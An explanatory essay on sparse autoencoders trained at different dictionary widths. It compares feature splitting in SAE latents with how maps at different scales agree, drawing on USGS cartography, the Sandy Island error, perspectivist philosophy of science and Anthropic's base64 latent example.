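# Sparse Autoencoders of Different Widths and the Analogy with Maps at Different Scales

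## Sparse autoencoders and the choice of dictionary width

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. For each piece of input, it rewrites that activity as a short list of entries from a learned dictionary, and researchers try to work out what each entry stands for. They choose the number of entries in the dictionary, called its width, before training. Different widths give different entries, even for the same larger network and data. For example, a small dictionary may have one entry for base64 text (binary data written out as letters and digits) where a larger one has three.

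The disagreement between these lists is awkward for anyone who hoped the dictionary would list what the network really contains. One reply is that the dictionaries are like maps. Winther's *Models and Maps* recounts the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's 1953 argument that cartographers must choose a scale and a projection before they can begin, and that choosing does not falsify the result, because "the only alternative is no map at all". A road atlas and a hiking map of one valley share few marks and can both be right. Perspectival realism is a more general position of this kind in the philosophy of science. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perspectivism in Science* describes it as belief in a mind-independent world that theories track, combined with an admission that scientific knowledge depends on the context that produced it. But we can accept different maps of the same place because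 anybody can check that they agree with one another. Whether dictionaries of different widths agree in this way depends on what an SAE computes.

### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for every token, called activations, with one number per neuron. This list can be treated as an arrow, or vector, in a space with one dimension per neuron. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023), the Anthropic paper that made SAEs popular, studied a tiny language model with a single layer of 512 neurons, so each token had a vector in 512 dimensions.

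Reading such a vector one neuron at a time mostly fails, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. One neuron in that model responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. In Inception v1, an older image-recognition network, one neuron responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

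Superposition is one proposed explanation. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), defines it as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog". Researchers usually assume that each feature has its own direction in the activation space, and that the activation vector is roughly the sum of the directions of the features present. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to each other, so any additional direction must overlap with some of the others.

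Features can overlap with little error when they are rare. Suppose a layer has a single neuron that must carry two features. The first pushes the neuron to +1 and the second pushes it to −1, so a positive number signals the first and a negative number the second. This fails only when both features are present, because they cancel to 0, as if neither were there. If each feature appears independently in 1% of inputs, that happens once in 10,000 inputs. The scheme needs a cut-off at zero, which sets each feature's reading to 0 when the number has the opposite sign. The best purely linear reading leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained, however rare the features are. Three features fit into two dimensions in a similar way, with their directions 120 degrees apart. Each can be read exactly when it appears alone, but all three cancel to zero if they appear together at equal strength.

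Polysemantic neurons are not proof of superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that two features at right angles, turned 45 degrees away from the neuron axes, make both neurons respond to both features even though the features don't overlap. Bricken and colleagues also trained networks in which only one neuron could fire at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons were still polysemantic. To explain this, they consider one on/off neuron and four equally likely features, only one of which can be present at a time, each followed by a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model's average prediction loss is (3/4) ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69, so the polysemantic neuron predicts better.

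Superposition is still the main reason for building SAEs. If a network has more features than neurons, a dictionary needs more entries than there are neurons to list them all.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation vector into a long list of mostly zeros, and the decoder turns that list back into an approximation of the vector. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give an equation for each half. In lighter notation, they are

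$$f = \sigma(W_e\,x + b_e)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_d\,f + b_d$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector, and $W_e$ is a table of learned weights with one row per dictionary entry. Multiplying $W_e$ by $x$ gives each entry a score. The learned numbers $b_e$ shift these scores, and $\sigma$ sets most of them to zero, in the simplest design by setting every negative score to zero. The result, $f$, records which entries are active and how strongly. In the second equation, $W_d$ has one column per entry, a vector in the original activation space called the entry's decoder direction. The decoder multiplies each direction by its entry's activity and adds the results to a constant vector $b_d$ to produce the rebuilt activations $\hat{x}$.

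An encoder row and its matching decoder column together make up one latent. The number of latents is the dictionary width.

Training adjusts all these weights to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over a great many activation vectors (8 billion of them, for Bricken and colleagues):

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\,S(f)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the real vector and the rebuilt one. In the second term, $S$ measures how much latent activity the SAE used, and the sparsity coefficient $\lambda$ sets how heavily that counts. A dictionary with more latents than dimensions can rebuild a vector in many ways, and the second term favors those with few active latents. A higher $\lambda$ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction.

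In Bricken and colleagues' version, $S$ is the sum of the latents' activations. Training could lower this penalty by shrinking every activation and lengthening every decoder direction to compensate, without changing the reconstruction or which latents fire. Bricken and colleagues prevent this by fixing the length of every decoder direction at 1. Other designs drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the highest scores. Some also add a third term to the loss to revive dead latents, which no longer fire on any input.

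Three more quantities come up constantly in comparisons between SAEs:

- L0 is the average number of latents active on one input. Lower means sparser.
- Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions point the same way: multiply the two vectors entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by both lengths. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. Researchers use it to find the latent in one SAE that best matches a latent in another.
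- The seed fixes the random weights from which a training run starts. Two runs with the same width and data but different seeds can end with different latents.

Much of the literature uses "feature" both for what the SAE learns and for what the network contains, which assumes a disputed match between the two. Shi and colleagues call what the SAE learns a "latent" and reserve "feature" for what the network contains, whether or not any SAE finds it. The method has yet to establish that latents match features, and the gap can be large. One SAE for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet has 34 million latents, of which roughly 12 million ever fire, and neither number is a count of Claude's features.

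### One vector, two dictionaries

To see what width changes, suppose a layer has two neurons and some input gives the activation vector (4, 3). A narrow dictionary has two latents, A with decoder direction (1, 0) and B with direction (0, 1). A wide dictionary adds two more, C with direction (0.8, 0.6) and D with direction (0.6, 0.8). All four directions have length 1. We leave out the constant vector, let $S$ be the sum of the latent activations, and set $\lambda$ to 0.5.

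| Dictionary | Active latents | Rebuilt vector | Reconstruction error | L0 | Sum of activations | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two latents, both in use | A at 4, B at 3 | (4, 3) | 0 | 2 | 7 | 3.5 |
| Two latents, only one in use | A at 4 | (4, 0) | 9 | 1 | 4 | 11 |
| Four latents | C at 5 | (4, 3) | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2.5 |

On this input, the narrow dictionary can be either accurate or very sparse, but the wide one can be both. The wide dictionary's loss is lower than that of the two-latent reconstruction at any positive $\lambda$, because $5\lambda$ is less than $7\lambda$.

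The wide dictionary doesn't necessarily describe the network better. The network may have a feature for "blue" along A and a feature for "square" along B, and add them when the input is a blue square. In that case, the narrow dictionary has found both features, and C is a composed latent, a single entry for a combination of two features that the network keeps separate. Alternatively, the network may have a single feature along C, which the narrow dictionary describes awkwardly as a mixture of A and B. The activation vector is (4, 3) in both cases, and all the numbers in the table are the same. The cosine similarities are also the same, 0.8 between C and A and 0.6 between C and B, so none of these measurements can show which case is true.

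A second input has the vector (3, 4). The narrow dictionary again uses A and B, in different amounts, while the wide one can use D alone, so inputs that shared latent A in the narrow dictionary have separate latents in the wide one. Feature splitting is the replacement of one broad latent in a narrow dictionary by several narrower ones in a wider dictionary. Bricken and colleagues chose the name, which is slightly unfortunate because the latents split while the network's features stay the same.

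### Who chooses the width

The person training the SAE chooses the dictionary width, often as a multiple of the number of input activations. Practitioners call this multiple the expansion factor. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries from 512 latents (a factor of 1) to 131,072 (a factor of 256) and did most of their detailed analysis on one with 4,096.

The loss can't identify the right width. A wider dictionary can always copy a narrower one and leave its extra latents inactive, so the lowest achievable loss never rises as the width grows. In practice the reconstruction error keeps falling too. Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI language model from 2019, with the same sparsity coefficient throughout. The SAEs' error fell from 2.72 at 768 latents to 1.14 at 98,304. The first doubling of the width reduced the error by 0.50 and the last by 0.07, so the improvement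 shrank, but no width stood out as a stopping point. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) notes that, at the extreme, a dictionary with one latent per data point can be optimal.

A lower loss also does not mean that the extra latents represent extra features. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues in which the data are two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions, so there are two features by construction. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents has a lower loss than the best possible dictionary of two latents at every sparsity coefficient up to about 7.

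So people use other criteria, which vary a good deal. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) chooses an expansion factor of 4 from reconstruction diagnostics alone, without examining what the latents mean. *Med-SegLens* (2026), which studies networks that outline structures in medical images, compares factors of 8, 16 and 32 and chooses 16, because 8 gave broad, vague latents and 32 left too many latents dead.

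*ELROND* (2026), on image generators, applies SAEs to gradients (which show how a network's output would change) instead of activations, and counts how many latents are used by at least one input. The count was 1,497 (73%) at a width of 2,048 and 9,228 (14%) at a width of 65,536. The paper adopts the smallest dictionary as the most efficient. This choice is sensible for saving capacity, but it doesn't show that the smallest dictionary had found everything, because the number of latents in use was still rising at the last increase in width.

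The best width can also depend on the criterion, even within one experiment. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) tries widths of 320, 640, 1,280 and 2,560 on a model that predicts deaths in hospital. Faithfulness is how much the model's prediction depends on the inputs that the explanation highlights, and the main score for it is best at 640. Plausibility is how well those inputs match the clinically relevant ones, and its scores are best at 1,280.

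Some early researchers hoped for a better test. *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers*, which repeated experiments by the AI safety company Conjecture, treated agreement between dictionaries of different sizes as the sign of a correct decomposition. It matched each latent in a smaller dictionary to the most similar one in a larger dictionary, and in one layer of a very small language model the matches were close. This is encouraging, but the comparison runs only from the smaller dictionary to the larger one, so the score would be just as high if the larger dictionary also contained thousands of latents with no match in the smaller one.

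Bricken and colleagues left two possibilities open. One is that there is an ideal list of features, which a dictionary of unlimited size would return. Smaller dictionaries would then describe the same concepts less specifically, the exact width would matter little, and a narrow dictionary would be a useful summary. The other is that there is no well-defined correct number of features. Smith (2024) gives a reason to take the second possibility seriously in *The 'Strong' Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong*, arguing that it is hard to say whether "dog" is a simple concept or a compound of all the breeds, and therefore how finely a list of simple concepts should divide things. Leask and colleagues call the choice of width subjective and advise trying several for the task at hand, but concede that their own methods don't determine which size to use.

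The comparison with maps could hold in either case. A map of Norway has no correct number of symbols, and people don't consider that a flaw. But if a coarse map and a detailed one both show Bergen, people expect it to be in the same place.

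## What makes maps of one area at different scales agree

The U.S. Geological Survey publishes topographic maps at several scales. At 1:24,000, one inch on the map represents 24,000 inches, or 2,000 feet, on the ground. At 1:100,000, one inch represents about 1.6 miles. Cartographers call 1:24,000 the larger scale because 1/24,000 is the larger fraction, so a large-scale map shows a small area in detail. One 1:100,000 sheet covers the same ground as 32 sheets at 1:24,000 and shows each square mile in about one-seventeenth of the space.

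### Deriving one sheet from another

The two kinds of sheet agree largely because USGS makes the smaller-scale sheets from the larger-scale ones. *Cartography at the U.S. Geological Survey*, by Ogrosky, Gwynn and Jannace, describes the process used in the 1980s. Technicians laid reduced photographs of the 1:24,000 sheets side by side on a computer-generated grid and transferred the combined image to a coated plastic film. They then traced the image by cutting each line into the coating, deciding as they went which features to keep and how to redraw them. They could add newer features from aerial photographs, without checking them on the ground. According to Doumbouya (2024), in *USGS Adds 100K Topo Scale to OnDemand Map Products*, a free USGS web application now builds either kind of sheet on request from the agency's latest data and usually emails it within 24 hours.

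Cartographers call the redrawing generalization. Raposo (2017), in *Scale and Generalization*, lists a dozen or so operations, of which four do most of the work here:

- Selection keeps some objects and drops the rest.
- Aggregation merges neighboring objects. Even at 1:24,000, USGS covers dense parts of towns with a gray tint, because separate building symbols would overlap.
- Simplification takes small bends out of rivers, roads and contour lines.
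- Displacement moves an object away from its true position to keep the map readable.

Whether cartographers include an object on a map depends on its surroundings as well as on the object itself. According to the USGS handbook *Maps for America*, they may show something as a landmark in empty country but leave out the same kind of thing in a crowded district.

Some displacement is unavoidable. A road drawn at its true width would be too thin to see, so on 1:62,500 maps USGS draws roads as if they were at least 90 feet wide, which makes a line about 0.017 inches wide. On a 1:100,000 map, the same line covers 144 feet of ground. If a road and a railway run side by side with 60 feet between their centers, lines of that width would overlap, so a cartographer who wants to show both has to move them at least 84 feet further apart. Raposo describes how taking the bends out of a river can leave a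 riverside city on the wrong bank, so that the city has to move too. Its position is then less accurate, but the map shows it on the correct bank, which matters more to most readers.

### How many objects survive

In 1966 Töpfer and Pillewizer proposed a formula for how many objects to keep, often called the Radical Law:

$$n_f = n_a\sqrt{M_a / M_f}$$

Here $n_a$ is the number of objects on the source map, $n_f$ is the number on the derived map, and $M_a$ and $M_f$ are the denominators of their scales. From 1:24,000 to 1:100,000, the square root of 24,000/100,000 is 0.49, so a cartographer with 1,000 objects keeps 490. The same area takes up about 6% as much paper on the new map, which therefore has more than eight times as many objects per square inch. This is one reason cartographers also have to merge and simplify objects.

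*Application of the Radical Law in Generalization of National Hydrography Data* (Wilmer and Brewer, 2010) compared the formula with USGS stream data for 14 river basins, using total stream length instead of the number of streams. Five of the basins are in Vermont, where even more detailed data exist, at 1:4,800.

| Change of scale | Basins | Share of stream length the formula gives | Average share on the actual maps |
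|---|---|---|---|
| 1:24,000 to 1:100,000 | Nine outside Vermont | 49.0% | 52% |
| 1:24,000 to 1:2,000,000 | Nine outside Vermont | 11.0% | 6.6% |
| 1:100,000 to 1:2,000,000 | Nine outside Vermont | 22.4% | 12.7% |
| 1:4,800 to 1:24,000 | Five in Vermont | 44.7% | 71.5% |

The formula does well for one step and badly for the others. Wilmer and Brewer also cite a study of roads in which 97% survived the change from 1:1,000 to 1:20,000, where the formula gives 22%. They suggest multiplying the formula by a constant, 1.7 for changes that start from the most detailed maps and 0.6 for changes that end at very small scales. The constants are a fairly crude patch to fit the data, but they preserve a useful property of the original formula, that the result doesn't depend on the intermediate scales. Going from 1:4,800 to 1:24,000 and then to 1:100,000 leaves 44.7% of 49.0%, or 21.9%, the same as going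 straight to 1:100,000. A correction that varied smoothly with scale would have lost that property.

The formula also doesn't specify which objects to keep, as its critics have often pointed out. For streams, Wilmer and Brewer used a USGS tool that estimates how much land drains through each stretch and removes the stretches with the least until the map reaches a chosen density. They then cut off short leftover tributaries and smoothed the remaining lines, ignoring bends smaller than about 100 meters for a 1:100,000 map. To check the result against the existing 1:100,000 data, they divided the length of the matching streams by that length plus the length of streams wrongly left out and streams wrongly included. For example, 80 km of matches with 10 km missing and 10 km extra scores 0.8. Because extra streams lower the score, a map can't score high just by showing everything.

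Other USGS work makes the relation between scales more explicit. Stauffer, Roche and Webinger describe a prototype that tags each object in the 1:24,000 data with the smallest scale at which a map should still show it, for eight scales down to 1:5,000,000. Every object on a coarse map made with these tags is therefore also in the detailed data. Stanislawski, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of density pattern retention of generalized data*, study patterns instead of single objects. How densely streams or contours cover an area reflects its bedrock and climate, so a cartographer who thinned every area to the same density would lose that information.

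### Projection

Two maps can agree even if they use different projections. A projection is a formula that turns latitude and longitude into a position on flat paper. The Earth's surface is curved, so every projection distorts something, such as areas, shapes or distances.

Take a globe with a radius $R$ of 10 cm and two simple projections of it. In the equirectangular projection, a place at latitude $\varphi$ (in radians) goes at a height $y = R\varphi$ above the equator. In the Mercator projection, the height is

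$$y = R \ln \tan\left(\frac{\pi}{4} + \frac{\varphi}{2}\right)$$

Bergen lies at about 60° north, or 1.047 radians. It is 10.5 cm above the equator on the equirectangular map and 13.2 cm above it on the Mercator map. These positions agree, because the inverse Mercator formula, $\varphi = 2\arctan(e^{y/R}) - \pi/2$, converts 13.2 cm back to 60°, and the equirectangular formula converts 60° to 10.5 cm. So we can calculate from one map where Bergen should be on the other, and then check. Nobody adjusts the formulas to make Bergen fit, so a mismatch would mean a real error.

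USGS put its 1:100,000 maps on the Universal Transverse Mercator grid, which divides the world into 60 strips and projects each one separately. Map users can match points between strips, or with maps on any other projection, by their latitude and longitude.

Raposo likens generalization to projection, because both keep some properties of the data and lose others. However, a cartographer can undo a projection exactly but can't recover the streams missing from a 1:100,000 sheet. Cartographers can convert positions exactly in both directions, but they convert contents by rules of thumb that work in only one.

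### Accuracy to a stated tolerance

Positions on a map are always approximate, so agreement has to mean agreement within some limit. The U.S. National Map Accuracy Standards, which USGS's *Map Accuracy* reproduces, set one. On maps at 1:20,000 or smaller scales, no more than 10% of the tested points may be off by more than 1/50 inch. This is a fixed distance on paper, so it covers more ground on a smaller-scale map:

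- At 1:24,000, it is 24,000/50 = 480 inches, or 40 feet.
- At 1:100,000, it is 100,000/50 = 2,000 inches, or about 167 feet.

Pima County, Arizona, gives the same two figures in its map data documentation. A crossroads could therefore be 40 feet too far east on the 1:24,000 sheet and 167 feet too far west on the 1:100,000 sheet, and the two positions would be 207 feet apart but both within tolerance. If they were 300 feet apart, at least one would be outside it. The road and railway that a cartographer had to move 84 feet further apart are also within tolerance at 1:100,000, but a railway 84 feet out of place at 1:24,000 would be outside it.

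Testers compare the map with a more accurate survey. USGS tests its own maps, and only a small sample of them. For a sheet picked at random, its staff chose 20 points, and field teams measured their true positions. The sheet could pass even if two of the 20 were wrong by any distance. For heights, 90% of the tested points must be right to within half the contour interval, the height difference between neighboring contour lines.

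The standards apply only to well-defined points, such as survey markers and right-angle road intersections. They exclude intersections where roads meet at a narrow angle, because nobody can say precisely enough where the roads cross. They also exclude timber lines and soil boundaries. The test checks only points that the map shows, so leaving out a village doesn't count as an error. The standards set no numerical tolerance for names or road classifications.

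A tolerance also applies only at a particular scale. USGS's *Known issues topoBuilder and OnDemand Topo* warns that the generalized data behind the 1:100,000 sheets are suitable for display only at that scale. If the sheets were enlarged to 1:24,000, a 167-foot error that was acceptable at 1:100,000 would measure 1/12 inch on paper, about four times the limit. Measurements taken from a map also change with scale. Raposo shows that simplifying the outline of Tennessee changes its calculated area, and the length of a coastline is known to vary even more.

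### Artifacts, and how a new survey exposes them

Some marks on a map come from the mapmaking, not the land. The geographer Mark Monmonier calls the routine distortions white lies, and thinks small-scale maps have less capacity for truth than large-scale ones. That is generally fair, but in one Texas basin Wilmer and Brewer noticed that the 1:24,000 data seemed to lack streams that the 1:100,000 data include. In Maine they found that the density of streams changed abruptly at the edges of the original paper sheets, because the compilers of different sheets had applied the same rules differently.

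A much larger artifact survived for over a century. Seton et al. (2013), in *Obituary*, describe Sandy Island, which maps placed in the Coral Sea, about 500 km northwest of New Caledonia. A whaling ship reported it in 1876, and a British chart showed it in 1908. Later navigators couldn't find it, and the French and Australian hydrographic services took it off their charts in 1974 and 1985, but it remained in scientific data sets and Google Earth, about 25 km long and 5 km wide. In 2012 a research ship sailed to the spot, and its crew saw only open sea. The ship's soundings, along a line 5 km south of the supposed island, showed water at least 1,300 meters deep, in agreement with earlier Australian soundings. Seton et al. suggest that the whalers may have seen floating pumice, though a navigational or copying error would also explain the report.

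When the news came out, some scientists argued that the island must be real because several data sets showed it. Those data sets agreed because they shared a source. Three gave the island's height as one or two meters above sea level, and satellite records of sea temperature had a gap there, as they would over land. The producers of all these data sets had used a "land mask", a file that marks which parts of the globe are land, and the masks all came from one digital coastline database that had copied the error from old charts.

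The same is true, in a harmless way, of the USGS sheets. If a 1:24,000 sheet has a bridge in the wrong place, the 1:100,000 sheet that technicians trace from it will probably repeat the error. Their agreement shows that the tracing was careful. Finding the error takes field teams or a similar check, such as comparison with aerial photographs. USGS's *How accurate are US Topo maps* cites the good match between the current series' map data and photographs accurate to about 6 meters as evidence that the maps meet the old standards.

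### Five tests

When maps of the same area at different scales agree in the ordinary sense, they pass five tests. We can ask whether SAEs of different widths pass them too.

1. One territory: both maps cover the same ground. For SAEs, this means activations from the same layer of the same network, on the same kind of input.
2. A known conversion: there is a rule, settled in advance, that leads from one map to the other. Two SAEs for one layer have a head start here, because their decoder directions are vectors in the same activation space. But training them separately provides no rule for which latents of one should turn into which latents of the other.
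3. Accuracy to a stated tolerance: somebody has said how much error is too much, and both maps stay within it. We can always measure an SAE's reconstruction error, but the measurement only becomes a test when there is a limit.
4. Contents that can be matched: each object on the coarse map corresponds to an object or group of objects on the detailed one, and the objects missing from the coarse map are ones that its rules of selection would drop. This has to work in both directions, unlike the matching in the early replication of Conjecture's experiments.
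5. A check independent of the map: a new survey could show that both maps are wrong. For SAEs, a simple version is a property of the input that anybody can establish without an SAE, such as which language a sentence is in.

A map can pass one of these tests and fail another. The data sets with Sandy Island covered the same ocean, used the same coordinates and matched each other, but a ship had to go there to show that they were wrong. The diagram of the London Underground would fail any reasonable tolerance for position, yet its stations match the real ones and come in the right order along each line, which is what passengers need.

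### Can several partial maps all be true?

Philosophers have used maps like these to argue that science can have several partial accounts of one thing without any of them being false. Ronald Giere, whose *Scientific Perspectivism* (2006) made the position prominent, compared street, subway and geological maps of Manhattan. Each shows the island from a perspective that depends on what people want to know, and no map serves every purpose. Giere preferred to call maps more or less accurate, not true or false. But the accuracy of a subway map depends on where the subway runs, whatever the mapmaker's interests are.

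Philip Kitcher argued in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001) that there is no ideal atlas of which every existing map is a fragment, because mapmakers include what their users find significant, and that changes over time. He thought the same of a complete account of nature. A particular map can still be right or wrong about what it shows. Old USGS instructions show how significance affects mapmaking. They set the scale of a survey partly by public importance, with 1:62,500 for most of the Mississippi basin and 1:125,000 for much of the mountains and deserts of Arizona and New Mexico, since the desert was no simpler than the basin but fewer people needed to know about it.

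Michela Massimi calls her version of perspectivism perspectival realism. In their introduction to *Understanding Perspectivism* (2020), Massimi and McCoy write that perspectivism implies pluralism, the acceptance of several accounts, but that a pluralist need not be a perspectivist. They also stress that the plurality in the case studies they collected lies in people's explanations and aims. None of the contributors claims that different perspectives create different facts.

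In *Deflationary Metaphysics and the Natures of Maps* (2001), Sergio Sismondo and Nicholas Chrisman objected to the argument that scientific theories are like maps, shaped by conventions and goals but still true in a clear, literal sense. They concluded that real maps relate to what they map in too many different ways to support such a general claim. Any USGS sheet has examples. The symbol for a crossroads marks a place where a surveyor can stand, within 40 feet or so. A building that the cartographer has moved is in the wrong place but on the right side of the road. The gray tint over a town stands for buildings that the map doesn't show individually, and a contour is an imaginary line that nobody could find on the ground without instruments. "True like a map" could mean any of these. I think this objection is right, but it weakens the comparison with SAEs less than it might seem to, because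 the five tests check for particular kinds of agreement and don't need a general theory of how maps are true.

The vocabulary of SAE research implies a comparison with maps. Bricken and colleagues use the phrase "the same territory", and other researchers speak of a dictionary's "resolution" or "granularity". In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue on philosophical grounds for tolerating differences in granularity when explaining neural networks by their internal mechanisms. They object to the "One True Decomposition", the assumption that a network has a single natural division into parts. People who assume this see feature splitting as a defect, because they think at most one of the competing dictionaries can be correct.

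Williams and colleagues answer with an example from biology. A neuron's firing can be one simple step in an account of a brain circuit, but in an account of the neuron itself it is a complicated process in which ion channels, the tiny gates in the cell's membrane, open and close. Neither level is more real, and which one matters depends on the researcher's goal. They conclude that we should judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. The best one for detecting deception may therefore differ from the best one for controlling a model's outputs.

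The argument shows that dictionaries shouldn't be rejected just because they differ, but it doesn't show that any particular pair is compatible. Biologists can explain how the opening and closing of ion channels makes a neuron fire, but two separately trained dictionaries don't come with a known way to convert between them. Usefulness is also a looser standard than accuracy, since a chart showing the nonexistent Sandy Island would still have been useful to anyone sailing elsewhere.

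Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, take a view closer to the one that Williams and colleagues criticize. They argue that a network's internal computations contain a unique ideal explanation of its behavior, the "ur-explanation". Other explanations are faithful to the extent that the activations they give at each layer closely match the network's own. This view still leaves room for pluralism, because one territory can have many maps. But matching activations doesn't settle which dictionary is right. In the example of the blue square, both dictionaries rebuilt the vector exactly.

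Researchers can read every activation in a network exactly, but they disagree about where one feature ends and the next begins. The map accuracy standards treat road intersections and timber lines differently for a similar reason. A surveyor can find an intersection on the ground, but the edge of a wood is partly a matter of judgment. If a network's features are like intersections, two dictionaries that put them in different places can't both be accurate, but if they are more like timber lines, the dictionaries could differ without either being wrong.

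## Base64 text in dictionaries of 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents

Bricken and colleagues introduced the idea that a narrow dictionary is a coarse map of a network's features, and they also gave the best example of it. They trained a series of SAEs of increasing width on the 512 neurons of their one-layer language model, all with the same sparsity coefficient. The first three had 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents.

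They chose such a small model partly because it probably has fewer features to find, and partly because a latent's effect on the model's output is easy to calculate. Multiplying a latent's decoder direction by the weights that lead from the layer to the output gives each token in the vocabulary a number called its logit weight. If a token's logit weight is high, the latent makes that token more likely to come next. SAE training never uses the model's output, so logit weights are separate evidence of what a latent does.

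### From one base64 latent to three

Base64 is a way of writing data with 64 characters (capital and small letters, the ten digits and two symbols). In the 512-latent dictionary, a single latent seems to fire on every token of base64 text, and its logit weights favor more base64. The 4,096-latent dictionary has three base64 latents, which together seem to cover the same tokens as that single latent. The 16,384-latent dictionary has many more.

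One of the three latents fires mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. Their logit weights are similar, except that the digit latent gives far lower weights to digits. This is because the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, joins neighboring digits. It cuts "Bq89mp" into "Bq", "89" and "mp", for example, so a token that is a single digit can't be followed by another digit, even if the base64 string is random. The two latents therefore reflect a real regularity in the model's input, although it comes from the tokenizer and not from base64.

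The third latent fired on some base64 strings and not others, with no obvious rule. The first clue was its strong response to the token ICAgICAg, which encodes six spaces in a row. Base64 takes three bytes at a time, splits their 24 bits into four groups of six, and writes each group as one character. ASCII, the standard code for basic English text, stores a space as the byte 00100000, so three spaces split into 001000, 000010, 000000 and 100000, or 8, 2, 0 and 32. Base64 numbers the capital letters from A = 0 and the lowercase letters from a = 26, so three spaces become ICAg.

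Bricken and colleagues then ran the strongest examples for all three latents through a base64 decoder. Only the third latent's examples contained stretches that decoded to ASCII text, which is unlikely to be chance. Twelve random base64 characters encode nine bytes, and because only 95 of the 256 possible bytes are printable ASCII characters, all nine are printable about once in 7,500 tries.

Other latents in the same dictionary split up text in a similar way. The main latent for Arabic script didn't fire on several instances of the prefix "al-" ("the"), but another Arabic latent fired on exactly those instances. Other splits make less sense. According to Shi and colleagues, Makelov and colleagues found a simple either/or property of the prompt spread over at least ten latents in GPT-2 Small, each of which fired on a small set of prompts with no recognizable theme.

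### Linking latents across widths

Bricken and colleagues traced latents from one width to the next by comparing how strongly the latents fired on a large set of tokens. For each pair of latents, they calculated the cosine similarity of the activations twice, once over only the tokens on which the first latent fired and once over only those on which the second fired. They linked the pair if the higher value exceeded about 0.4.

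Suppose a broad latent fires with strength 1 on 100 tokens, and a narrow one fires with strength 1 on ten of them. Over all the tokens, their cosine similarity is 10/(√100 × √10), or 0.32, too low for a link. Over the narrow latent's ten tokens alone it is 1, so the method links them. The method is rather lenient, because a latent that fired equally on every token would link to almost everything. A link shows that one latent's tokens fall largely within the other's, but doesn't prove that the two represent the same thing. Bricken and colleagues chose the threshold to keep the diagram small enough to read while still showing some variety.

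They also plotted the decoder directions of all three dictionaries together using UMAP, a program that places high-dimensional vectors on a plane and tries to keep similar ones close. Latents for base64 and for Arabic script formed tight clusters. According to a caption in Bricken (2025), *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks*, the doctoral thesis that reprints the study, the wider dictionaries' latents cluster in the same places as the narrow one's. This supports the comparison with maps, but the plot is weak evidence because UMAP distorts distances and, unlike the Mercator projection, has no inverse formula.

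Their diagram for mathematics and physics starts from three latents for technical writing in the 512-latent dictionary. One fires mainly on "the" in mathematical prose. The logit weights show how its more specialized counterparts differ:

| Width | Subject | Words that the latent makes more likely after "the" |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | Mathematics in general | denominator, remainder, theorem |
| 16,384 | Machine learning | dataset, classifier |
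| 16,384 | Abstract algebra and topology | quotient, subgroup |
| 16,384 | Gravitation and field theory | gauge, Lagrangian, spacetime |

Latents at one width can "split and merge" to form those at the next, so the links in this diagram don't form a tree. This makes sense if the wider dictionary combines two ways of sorting text. A narrow dictionary might have one latent for "the" and another for physics, and a wider one might have a latent for "the" in physics, with both as parents. Bricken and colleagues often saw latents for a token or a subject turn into latents for a token within a subject. One of their wider dictionaries has over a hundred latents that respond mainly to "the", each in a different context.

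Merging makes it harder to follow a latent through several widths. Wilmer and Brewer's formula for streams gives the same result with or without an intermediate scale. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports a similar check on SAEs of three widths trained on embeddings of astrophysics texts. Matching the narrowest dictionary to the widest directly often gave different sets of latents from matching them through the middle one. Nearly all the sets that agreed perfectly had three latents or fewer, and the other sets generally had an overlap between 0 and 0.6.

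### Latents that look like errors

The narrow dictionaries also had latents that looked like mistakes. Many fired on a single token, apparently every time it appeared. One of these tokens was the "P" at the start of words such as "Pattern", which the tokenizer splits into "P" and "attern". Such a latent is odd because the model could learn what usually follows "P" from simple statistics about pairs of tokens, without using this layer.

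Wider dictionaries had many latents for "P", each firing in different contexts and favoring different next tokens. Bricken and colleagues concluded that the network has many features for "P" in different contexts, which are too similar for a narrow dictionary to separate. Similarly, a road that stops in open country on a small-scale map looks like an error until a larger-scale map shows the farm at its end.

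Bricken and colleagues suggest that a strange latent may combine several features and would make sense if it split further, or may be very narrow and make sense on closer study. Almost any strange latent could fit one of these descriptions, so the explanation could be used too freely. It is convincing for "P" and for the third base64 latent because Bricken and colleagues found the missing contexts.

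Some latents are errors, or at least useless. Of the 4,096 latents in the second dictionary, 168 never fired on 100 million tokens, and 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million. Hardly any of these rarely firing latents had an interpretation, and Bricken and colleagues think they come from the training process, not from the network. Their analysis leaves out both groups, which make up 11% of the dictionary.

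### An ideal set of features

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an ideal list of features, many of which come in clusters with similar directions. A narrow dictionary has too few latents to give each feature its own, so it would cover "approximately the same territory" with broader latents.

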